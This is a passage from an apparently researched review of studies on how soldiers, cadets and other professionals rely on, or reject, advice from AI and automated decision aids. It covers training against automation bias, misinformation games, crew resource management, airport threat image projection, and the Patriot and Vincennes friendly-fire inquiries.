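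Even the adjusted figures understate how often people abandoned a correct answer, because some participants had already chosen the wrong answer that the AI then recommended. If first answers were as accurate as they had been during practice, cadets gave up a correct answer in about 11% of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted them, and the public did so in about 35%. These are rough estimates, because the paper does not report how accurate the first answers were in these rounds.

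The counts for correct advice are harder to interpret. About half of the advice was correct, so cadets received correct advice in roughly 258 trials and the public in roughly 796. The paper reports 229 and 718 rejections, or about 90% of the correct advice in each group. That is far too many to be real rejections, because in many of these trials the participant must already have been right. The count seems to include everyone who did not switch, even people who agreed with the advice.

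The experiment therefore does not establish that the groups were equally averse to good advice, and the cadets may have been better or worse than the public at accepting corrections. To find out, the researchers would need to count only the trials in which correct advice contradicted a wrong first answer, as relative AI reliance does. By subtraction, cadets switched to correct advice in about 30 trials, but a slightly uneven split between correct and wrong advice would change that number considerably.

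The main result, fewer commission errors, could mean that the cadets were better at telling good advice from bad, or only that they were surer of their own answers.

### Whether training explains the gap

Kahn and colleagues suggest that education at West Point may have protected the cadets. All cadets learn about military technology and decision-making, whatever subject they study, and the academy teaches them to work with AI. Cadets also expect to use such systems in combat, which gives them a reason to take the risks seriously. But the researchers say they "cannot definitively prove" that training made the difference.

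People were not randomly assigned to attend West Point or receive its AI teaching. The academy selects its students, and young people who want to become army officers may already differ from others their age. The researchers did not test the cadets on arrival, so they could not tell whether the cadets improved.

Another problem is that the public was surveyed in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, and millions of people began using chatbots in between. The researchers argue that this hardly matters, because identifying aircraft doesn't require knowledge of technology and most people's understanding of AI has probably changed little. But they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI reflects the tools that appeared in those years. A public group surveyed in 2025 might have looked more like the cadets.

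The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft. The public identified 52%, about what guessing would achieve with two options. It is reasonable for someone who is guessing to switch answers when a trained adviser disagrees, but the switch counts as automation bias if the advice is wrong.

The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which is the best evidence that skill was not the whole explanation. But five aircraft are a crude test of skill, because someone who guesses every time will get at least four right almost one time in five. The adjustment therefore probably removed only part of the difference in skill between the groups.

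The two groups may also have differed in effort, since the cadets were invited by the director of their own course, whereas the public were recruited by polling firms. Anyone who clicked through the survey without looking would score about 50% in practice and sometimes switch answers for no reason. The public participants also lived in nine countries, and country is not among the factors listed for the adjusted comparison.

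Cadets had more background in AI than the public, with an average score of 0.41 against 0.25. But once the analysis separated the two groups, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. If teaching about AI had protected the cadets, people with more of this background should have made fewer errors. The score may be too crude to capture what the academy teaches, or general military training may matter more than knowledge of AI. The study tested neither explanation.

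Some press coverage claimed more than the researchers did. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented a difference between two groups as a finding about training. The article also described the error as trusting "a mistaken chatbot", although the participants received one-line recommendations about aircraft. Michael Horowitz was more careful, telling Defense One that the result suggests such training "could be effective" and that the cadets' training was probably not typical of the armed forces.

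The paper is not entirely consistent about what caused the gap. Its discussion says the cause is beyond its scope, but its conclusion says the results suggest that education and training can reduce some biases. The experiment is a good reason to test that idea at West Point, perhaps by comparing cadets before and after a particular course.

### Approving strikes on AI advice

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an Israeli study published in July in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, found that soldiers tended to resist an AI system's targeting recommendations. Critics of military AI often fear the opposite, that soldiers will simply approve whatever such a system recommends. For the study, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI system that recommends military targets and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

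The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* outlines the project's simulated decisions, in which participants assess intelligence about a target from either an AI system or human analysts. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. The difference was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

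The researchers describe the reluctance as algorithm aversion. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky nevertheless calls the work a single study with clear limitations and argues for more research into what raises or lowers reliance on AI.

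The main comparison measured whether people approved a strike, not whether approving it was correct. Suppose 60% of officers approve a strike based on human intelligence and 50% approve the same strike based on AI intelligence. If the two sources are equally reliable, the officers' extra caution about the AI is unwarranted. If the AI makes more mistakes, that caution may be healthy. If both sources have mistaken a civilian home for a military target, both approval rates are far too high.

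For the same reason, the result shows only that the soldiers did not defer to the AI more than to human analysts. They could still have deferred too much to both, as the physicians in Gaube's experiment did, so the result doesn't show that soldiers are safe from automation bias.

Closing the gap may not be an improvement either. More detail might improve discrimination by helping an officer notice that the intelligence is old or describes the wrong building. But it might only lower the acceptance threshold by making every recommendation look more convincing. To find out which, the researchers would have to include targets that the AI had wrongly identified and see whether detail made officers reject them more often.

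A study by the US National Intelligence University (2023) did measure accuracy, and its results are somewhat encouraging. It reports that experienced professionals performed cognitive tasks more accurately with AI agents whose recommendations were easier to explain. They were also more accurate when they could choose how much explanation to receive, whichever level they chose, and having that choice made them dislike the AI less. But people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with more sophisticated algorithms, so better accuracy did not depend on enthusiasm for the AI.

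High stakes alone do not make people cautious about AI. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) describes two experiments in which participants decided whether ambiguous images showed enemies or civilians, received feedback from an AI agent, and then chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants did not know that the agent's feedback was random, and the researchers present the results as evidence of overtrust.

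The task did not model real military targeting, and the images were deliberately hard to read. People who cannot make out an image may welcome any second opinion, whereas the Israeli personnel judged a strike that was described to them and its likely harm. Participants' confidence in their own judgement may explain the difference in results more than their attitudes towards AI do.

### Advice from a familiar adviser

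In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues studied 62 US military cadets who had each worked with the same adviser for three months, whereas most experiments give participants a few minutes with an unfamiliar one. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets to a humanoid robot and 21 to a human. Both advisers gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats in a realistic command-and-control exercise.

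At the end of the programme, each cadet faced a wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians to sacrificing all the civilians to save the soldiers. After the cadets chose, the adviser recommended minimising the total number of deaths, which here meant sacrificing the civilians. The cadets answered again, and the adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting the civilians even though more people would die.

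| | Human adviser | Robot adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets who changed their answer after the first recommendation | 10 of 21 | 20 of 41 |
| Of those, cadets who changed again after the opposite recommendation | 10 of 10 | 18 of 20 |

Nearly half of the cadets changed their answer after the first recommendation, and almost all of these changed it again when the adviser reversed its position. About half of those who had changed their answer ended up back at their original one. The robot influenced cadets about as much as the human did, but with so few cadets, the result is compatible with a real difference of 25 percentage points in either direction.

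The adviser's advice still swayed the cadets after three months together. However, the study had no comparison group new to the adviser, so it cannot show whether familiarity made the cadets easier or harder to influence. It also cannot show overreliance, because the dilemma had no correct answer. A cadet who changed an answer may have been too obedient or may have heard a consideration that deserved more weight.

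Cadets heard one side of the argument, decided, and then heard the other side. Tossell and colleagues recommend that AI advisers present competing values together and make the trade-offs clear. In scenario exercises, an instructor could do the same by asking trainees to state the best case against an AI's recommendation before they respond to it, though the experiment did not test this.

### What officers say they would trust

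Surveys can show which features of an AI system matter to officers, and so what they might check before relying on it. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI system used in a war against a powerful enemy and rated how much they trusted the system in each. The descriptions varied randomly in nine features, including the system's accuracy, its autonomy, the civilian casualties it caused and the rules that governed it.

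On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most accurate systems and 0.59 for the least accurate. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Officers cared little about where the system operated (on the ground, in the air or in space) or which other countries had adopted it.

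Civilian harm affected trust the most. Trust was 0.31 lower when the system caused the most civilian casualties than when it caused the fewest, almost three times the difference in trust between the highest and lowest accuracy. One officer said that a strike system with no accountable human would need to be more than 95% accurate. These officers considered both how likely an error was and how serious it would be, as decision theory requires for a suitable acceptance threshold.

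The survey did not test whether officers would apply such a threshold well. It gave them the system's accuracy and the harm it had caused, but an officer who receives a real recommendation has to judge its accuracy before knowing the outcome. Lushenko also acknowledges that the survey could not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis.

In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko writes that the sample of nearly 100 officers was not representative of the US armed forces. A month later, almost 500 cadets from the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities, completed the same survey. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission.

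This can be consistent with the West Point study, in which cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, because the two studies compared cadets with different groups, and one measured opinions while the other measured choices. A cadet could express more trust in AI than a colonel and still be less easily misled than a civilian of the same age. Lushenko cites an earlier survey he conducted with Robert Sparrow, *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), as further evidence that military personnel want AI to support human judgement but do not want to hand decisions over to it.

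Lushenko treats trust largely as something armed forces need to build, because soldiers who distrust a useful system may not use it. This concern about underreliance is reasonable, but a programme that raised trust would also need to show that officers could still recognise a wrong recommendation.

### What the designs can say about training

Random assignment in these experiments supports some causal conclusions. Telling cadets that an adviser has been extensively tested makes them more likely to switch to its answer. Giving soldiers more detail about a target removes the difference in how they treat intelligence from AI and from humans. Both findings concern the information people receive with a recommendation, so instructors can use them when designing a briefing, but neither concerns a learned skill that people can use with another system.

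The results also suggest that soldiers don't all need the same training. A course that stressed the dangers of AI might suit people who accept its advice too readily, but it could do harm among personnel like those in the Israeli study if the AI's targets were as reliable as the human analysts'. Rank and experience may matter too, since senior officers and trainee officers differed in Lushenko's surveys.

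The results of the aircraft experiments also may not apply to more accurate AI, because half of the AI's recommendations were wrong. A cadet who was right 77% of the time alone was usually right to ignore it, since the AI would have been correct in only 23% of their disagreements. An aid that was right 90% of the time and made its mistakes independently of the cadet's would be correct in about 73% of disagreements. The same reluctance to switch that protected cadets in the experiment would lead them to reject mostly good advice from such an aid.

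## Evidence from other training in doubt and challenge

The experiments with soldiers did not compare trained people with untrained ones, and most trials of courses on AI advice were small. Other fields have tried to teach people to doubt the right things, and some have tested their training on far more people. Their results show what such training tends to change, how long the change lasts and whether it carries over to new situations.

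### Games against misinformation

In Bad News, a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes, the player runs a fake news outlet and tries to gain followers without losing credibility. To do this, the player uses six manipulation techniques, such as impersonating people, stirring up emotion and spreading conspiracy theories. The game is based on inoculation theory, the idea that exposure to a weakened version of a false argument helps people resist stronger versions. People have played it more than a million times.

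Early studies found that players rated false posts as less reliable after the game than before it. But players might have come to doubt true posts as well.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed data from five papers on Bad News and Go Viral!, a five-minute game about COVID-19. Participants had rated true and false items on a seven-point scale. The researchers treated each point on the scale as a possible cut-off and calculated the shares of true and false items rated at or above it. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and the area under it measures discrimination. This area is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. Unlike d′, it does not assume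 that people's impressions follow a bell curve. A separate index measured how sceptical participants were of all items, true or false.

The table shows the average change from before the game to after it, in standard deviations. The control groups played Tetris or nothing.

| | Game groups | Control groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | +0.17 | +0.09 | 0.08 |
| General scepticism | +0.57 | +0.16 | 0.41 |

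Chance could easily explain the difference in discrimination, but probably not the difference in scepticism. The games seem to have moved the acceptance threshold, much like the imaginary course in distrust. However, the analysis pooled only eight game groups and five control groups, and its results are compatible with a real gain in discrimination of nearly 0.4 standard deviations. It is therefore good evidence that the games made people more suspicious, but weaker evidence that they taught nothing else.

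New data gave a similar result. For *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four teams of Canadian undergraduates each ran their own version of an earlier Bad News experiment, with 353 participants in total. They used eight true posts instead of the original three, which made the effect on true news easier to detect. Among people who played Bad News, belief fell by 0.58 standard deviations for false posts and 0.51 for true ones, and their ability to tell the two apart did not change.

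Researchers who work on inoculation, including Sander van der Linden, one of the game's developers, replied with a much larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) pooled 33 experiments involving 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more sceptical overall.

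Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all 33 experiments in that analysis came from the same extended research group, so they could share a flaw that more data would not remove. For example, if the false items carried obvious but unrealistic signs of manipulation, people could learn to spot them without getting better at judging real news.

A trial in India illustrates how a flaw in the test materials can be mistaken for learning. Iyengar and colleagues tested 1,002 people and found a clear gain in discrimination after they played Bad News. But everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, used the same headlines with 150 Indian participants and swapped the order of the sets for about half of them. Neither discrimination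 nor scepticism changed measurably. Their trial was too small to rule out a slight benefit, but it should have detected one as large as the one Iyengar and colleagues found.

Other recent trials favour the games. The developers of Bad Vaxx, a game about vaccine misinformation, tested it in three randomised trials with 2,326 participants (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation*). Players became better at telling misinformation from other content. A version in which they fought misinformation worked better than one in which they spread it.

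The most useful finding for trainers is that feedback exercises after the game can help people tell true posts from false ones. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024), 191 people played Bad News and then rated 12 new posts, nine false and three true. Half of them, chosen at random, learned after each rating whether the post was real and which technique it used, if any. A week later, these participants trusted false posts less and true posts more than those who had only played the game. They had received no feedback on the posts in this later test, so they had not just memorised the answers. A second experiment with several kinds of feedback had similar results.

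The benefit looks much smaller outside the laboratory. Leder and colleagues also added feedback to the public version of Bad News and collected data from 2,558 players. According to Seabrooke and colleagues' figures, discrimination rose by only 0.06 standard deviations among players who received feedback. Scepticism rose by 0.16 standard deviations with feedback and by 0.35 without it. However, Leder's team could not assign these players at random.

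Little is known about how long these effects last. In one of the experiments that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed, the extra scepticism was gone after nine weeks unless participants had taken repeated tests in between. The benefit of feedback lasted at least a week.

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined results from 194,438 participants in 40 countries and found that people were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. Training that only adds suspicion would worsen the more common mistake, which is doubting true news. Similar training on AI advice could lead people who already reject too much of it to reject even more.

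Judging headlines resembles judging AI advice in that both tasks mix true and false items, and a person can do better on the false ones just by believing less. But a fake headline from an unknown account has no track record, whereas the user of a decision aid can often learn how reliable it has been and set an acceptance threshold accordingly. The games also teach people to spot signs of an intent to manipulate. An air-defence system that wrongly labels an aircraft "hostile" has no such intent, and the label looks the same as a correct one. The feedback exercise, in which people judge true and false items and find out each time whether they were right, seems most likely to carry over.

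### Debiasing games for analysts

Intelligence analysts are closer to the position of an officer with an AI recommendation, because they often have to test a conclusion that somebody already favours. People doing this tend to look for evidence that supports the conclusion, which is called confirmation bias. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded games meant to train analysts to avoid this and other biases.

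In one of them, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player searches for a neighbour entangled in a fraud at work and makes decisions that tempt them into biased reasoning. After each episode, experts explain the biases, and the player gets personal feedback on those decisions, followed by practice problems. In one kind of problem, a cake made with honey instead of sugar, along with other substitutions, turns out well. To find out whether the honey was responsible, the player should bake the cake again without honey and keep the other ingredients the same. Most people are tempted to keep the honey and change something else.

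*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared games of this kind with instructional videos. The table shows the smallest reduction in bias that each produced.

| | Immediately | At least two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 32% | 24% |
| Videos | 19% | 19% |

*Debiasing Decisions* also reports that the reductions extended to types of problem the training had not covered. On these minimum figures, the games' advantage over the videos shrank from 13 percentage points to about four. An organisation that wants lasting effects might therefore get most of them from a video, which is much cheaper to make.

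People taking these tests knew that someone was examining their reasoning, which may have reminded them to be careful. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested for an effect without that reminder. Business students at HEC Paris signed up for a session with the *Missing* game. They also worked through a business case in one of their ordinary courses, without being told that the two were connected. Because of the timetable, 182 students played the game before doing the case, and 108 had not yet played it.

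Each student had to decide whether a motor-racing team should enter a race or withdraw. The researchers based the case on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after launching in cold weather. The story and the prize money favoured racing. One graph showed engine failures at different temperatures and looked inconclusive. Students could see that the engine would almost certainly fail in the cold only if they compared this graph with a second one, which showed the races without failures.

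Racing was the wrong choice, but 72.2% of the untrained students and 58.8% of the trained students chose it. The original article describes the difference as a 29% reduction, but the journal's abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gives 19%, which matches these percentages.

Students picked their own sessions, so those who played early may have differed from the rest. They did score higher on a short test of reflective thinking. The difference in how many chose to race remained after the researchers adjusted for that score, grades and several other factors. It also remained among students who had played within three days before or after the case, who were probably more alike. In this group, 48.0% of the trained students and 72.7% of the untrained ones chose to race.

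It is less clear whether the effect lasted six weeks or was fading by then. Among students who had played up to 11 days before the case, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of the 57 who had played at least 43 days before it. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between these two groups, but the second group also does not differ clearly from the untrained students.

The main weakness here is that the students made only one decision, and the cautious option was correct. A course that simply made people more inclined to call things off would have produced the same result. Sellier and colleagues considered this explanation and found that trained students were less confident in their decisions, but that confidence did not account for the effect of training. Their analysis of the students' written reasons still leaves room for doubt. Trained students gave fewer arguments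 for racing (1.45 on average against 2.07), but they did not give significantly more arguments against it, and they did not pay more attention to temperature, the decisive evidence. They seem to have become less attached to the attractive option without getting better at finding its flaws. A second case in which the team ought to race would have helped distinguish caution from judgement.

The experiment nevertheless suggests that a single session can influence a decision that people do not know is a test, which the studies of AI training do not show. The lesson in the game also applies to AI advice, since an officer who sees the label "hostile" should look for evidence that would prove it wrong. Unlike that officer, though, the students had all the evidence in front of them and no adviser who had already interpreted it. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* notes that the finding comes from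 a single field experiment and that others need to repeat it in different kinds of work.

### Teaching junior aircrew to challenge the captain

Airlines have taught people for decades to question a source they normally trust. In December 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. Other crew members mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough to change the captain's plan. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, and ten people died.

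In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (1994) examined 37 accidents and found that crew members had failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's errors in 31 of them.

Crew resource management (CRM), which airlines began to teach around 1980, is meant to prevent this. It trains captains to invite objections and junior crew to raise them in increasingly direct terms, from a question to a clear statement that the aircraft is in danger. Courses usually combine classroom teaching with role play or a full simulated flight, and the crew then discuss how they worked together.

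The evidence becomes weaker the closer it gets to safety:

- **Attitudes.** Most trainees like the courses and agree more strongly afterwards that junior crew should speak up. O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues (2008), in *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness*, combined 16 evaluations and found a large effect on attitudes and a medium one on knowledge.
- **Observed behaviour.** The same analysis found a large effect on how crews behaved. Salas, Burke and colleagues (2001), in *Team Training in the Skies*, reviewed 58 published accounts and also concluded that training generally changed behaviour in the intended direction.
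- **Accidents.** Salas and colleagues could not determine whether CRM made flying safer, and O'Connor and colleagues had too little data to say.

Accidents are so rare that it is almost impossible to test properly whether CRM training prevents them. Suppose untrained crews had one serious accident per million flights and training halved that rate. Researchers would need about 50 million flights each with trained and untrained crews to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Airlines also introduced CRM while they were adopting better aircraft and warning systems, so researchers cannot tell from a fall in accidents how much the training contributed. Armed forces will have the same difficulty testing training to challenge AI advice if the errors that matter most occur only a few times a decade.

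Hospitals can measure outcomes more easily, because deaths after surgery are more common than air crashes. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) covers 108 hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Annual surgical mortality fell by 18% in the 74 hospitals that had received training based on CRM and by 7% in the 34 that had not. This is encouraging evidence that the approach works outside aviation. But the researchers did not assign hospitals at random, and the programme also introduced checklists and briefings, which may have saved lives even if staff became no more willing to object.

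In *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (1999), Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm report that pilots' acceptance of the training's basic ideas declined over time, even with refresher training. A few pilots rejected the ideas from the start, and some of those pilots liked them even less after the course. Programmes designed in the United States also worked less well in countries where people expect more deference to superiors. A course on challenging AI might likewise need to be repeated regularly and adapted somewhat to each service's culture.

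The junior officer in a cockpit has often noticed the problem but hesitates to mention it, and CRM addresses that hesitation. Most users of AI advice face a different obstacle. Students who followed false diagnoses in AutoCAMS had rarely taken in the contrary evidence, so teaching them to be assertive would not have helped.

A captain can also explain a decision. If a first officer questions the altitude and the captain has a good reason for it, the explanation takes only a few seconds, so it is safe to encourage a great many challenges. A radar label cannot provide any reasons beyond those its designers chose to display, so the user has to settle the doubt by other means. A language model can reply, but it may defend an error persuasively or give in to a user who is wrong. An exercise that rewards trainees for challenging the AI should therefore also check whether they settled the question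 correctly.

CRM is a much closer comparison when the objection must be made to another person. For example, a junior analyst may notice that an AI-generated target is wrong and have to tell a commander who wants to approve it. CRM is directly relevant to that conversation, and far more evidence supports it than supports any course on AI.

### Fictional threats at airport security

An airport screener may look at thousands of X-ray images without ever seeing a bomb. Rarity itself makes people worse at finding things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects on a screen. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Wolfe and other colleagues later tested newly trained airport screeners and found that professional training did not remove the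 effect.

Threat image projection tries to counteract it during normal work. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports the threat learns immediately that it was fictional, and one who overlooks it gets a message saying so. Screeners therefore see threats far more often than real ones occur, and they get feedback they would otherwise rarely receive.

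The best support for the principle comes from the laboratory. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues found that rarity mainly changed how readily people reported a target, while their ability to tell targets from other objects stayed much the same. Several attempts to correct this failed, but a series of short retraining periods with common targets and full feedback worked. Afterwards, people kept a better threshold for reporting targets when targets were rare again and they received no feedback.

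A shift in threshold is therefore easier to justify here than in the misinformation games. If long experience of harmless bags has made screeners too ready to clear them, becoming more suspicious corrects a mistake. It still produces more false alarms, but at an airport each one usually leads only to a second look or a hand search. It is harder to show that the projected images help screeners find real bombs, just as it is hard to show that CRM prevents crashes, because both bombs and crashes are rare.

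The images also test screeners' performance continuously. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, warn that assessing one person fairly requires pooling many responses. It also requires a large image library that represents the threats screeners are supposed to find and accounts for each image's difficulty. If the library is small, screeners could memorise the images without learning to detect threats.

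Users of a reliable decision aid are in a similar position to screeners, because wrong recommendations are rare. Planting an occasional false recommendation in their routine work might keep them alert for longer than a course would. The method would suit a radiology department, for instance, where software could leave a known cancer unmarked in an old image and reveal the omission as soon as the radiologist answers.

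Planting errors would be more dangerous in live operations. A fictional gun in an X-ray image disappears when the screener presses a button, but a fictional "hostile" label could lead a crew to fire before anyone revealed that it was false. Planted errors also make the aid seem less reliable than it is. If it makes one mistake in 200 recommendations and the trainers add two more, users see three times as many wrong recommendations as they otherwise would. They may then start to reject advice they should accept, and each rejection could have much worse consequences than searching a suitcase.

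## Records of real decisions with decision aids

Armed forces have used decision aids in combat since the 1980s. After some accidents, official inquiries reconstructed what the crew saw, what they had learned in training and what they did, sometimes to the second. These inquiries cover conditions that experiments usually leave out, such as broken equipment, missing information and real danger. They can show whether a crew's training fitted the situation, but not what the crew would have done with different training.

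### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements. Nine were successful against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and two destroyed friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, led the Army's study of the human errors behind the two shootings.

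The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew got no reply to its IFF (identification friend or foe) query because the aircraft's IFF equipment had failed without the airmen knowing. The track met all the criteria for a missile and the rules allowed the battery to defend itself, so it fired, killing both airmen.

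The inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had trained to recognise generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq, and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. If this crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. The crew made a commission error that doubt might have prevented, but waiting could have killed them if the software's classification had been correct.

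It is unclear how much time they had to think, as the British inquiry gives about one minute and Hawley gives less than ten seconds. A minute might be enough to ask a neighbouring battery what it could see, but ten seconds leaves time only for a practised reaction, in which case training in careful checking would have helped little.

Training was only one of the contributory factors the inquiry identified. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left the crew with a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second type of IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.

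Friendly aircraft also far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 flights for each engagement. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually. The board concluded that operating the system largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but not this war.

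Even within this campaign, it would have been wrong to trust all of Patriot's labels equally. When US crews engaged a supposed ballistic missile, the label was right in nine of ten cases. The only time they engaged a supposed anti-radiation missile, they hit the Tornado. These counts are tiny and leave out labels that did not lead to an engagement, but they illustrate why crews need to know which of a system's labels to doubt.

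The F/A-18 was lost differently, according to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the Tornado shooting, commanders kept the launchers on standby so they could check a target again before Patriot fired. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18 instead.

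The officer in this account either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what the order would do, so nobody considered a recommendation and decided to accept it. Practice with the system's modes might have helped more than practice in judging radar tracks. The precaution commanders added after the first accident also created a new way to fire by mistake.

Hawley had warned the Army about automatic operation in 1992, so he is not a neutral witness. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust the system too readily.

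### What the Army changed afterwards

When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles made the Army confident in automatic operation. According to Hawley, the Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but crew training did not cover this.

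After 2003, the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It added incidents like the two shootings to its training and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. Yet Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when crews met unscripted situations they had not trained for.

This resembles the AutoCAMS result that seeing one type of failure did not protect students against another. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, had warned that adding the anomalies of 2003 to exercises would not be enough, because the next ones might be different. They also noted that a scenario loses its training value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it. They thought operators must avoid both "blind faith in the system and wholesale mistrust".

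The repeated mistakes are weak evidence that training failed to transfer. Hawley gives no error rates and does not compare crews who had the new training with crews who did not. Before one major test in 2006, crews completed the scheduled training but did not reach its performance goals, so their errors may reflect poor training more than the limits of good training.

The Army made many other changes at the same time. It revised the software and tested moving decisions from two people in a van to a larger command post. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) recommended operating Patriot manually, avoiding isolated batteries and setting aside safe areas for friendly aircraft. If shootings became rarer, any of these changes could be the reason.

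The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, took the most drastic measure. After the second shooting, it withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. The batteries did not fire again in that campaign, so the absence of further accidents is not evidence about the crews' judgement. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission. The order removed most of the risk of overreliance but created a high risk of underreliance, and the Army was lucky that no more missiles came.

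### What the Vincennes crew misread

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both civilian and military aircraft used. The ship shot the airliner down about seven minutes later.

In Kahn and colleagues' account, the crew missed a correct identification by Aegis. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) supports only part of this account. Aegis tracked the aircraft accurately but could not identify its type. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that identifying the type was still a matter for human judgement. One crew member first labelled the contact "unknown-assumed enemy", and another soon identified it as an F-14 fighter.

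| | Data from the ship's main systems | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Rising steadily to about 13,000 feet | Falling, in the last 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire |
| IFF signal | Mode III, which airliners use but military aircraft can use too | Mode II, with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Type of aircraft | None given | F-14 |

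The Mode II signal probably came from another aircraft. The operator read it on a separate device and had set that device to the distance of the airfield. To follow the airliner, the operator would have had to keep changing the setting by hand. The device may therefore have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. In this respect the crew put too much trust in a reading that was probably genuine but came from something else.

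The altitude error was stranger, because the petty officer who kept reporting a descent had a console that would have shown a steady climb. The senior air-defence officer, who had a display directly in front of them, passed these reports to the captain without checking it, and later testified to having no reason to doubt colleagues who had always been reliable. The captain was watching large screens that could not show altitude.

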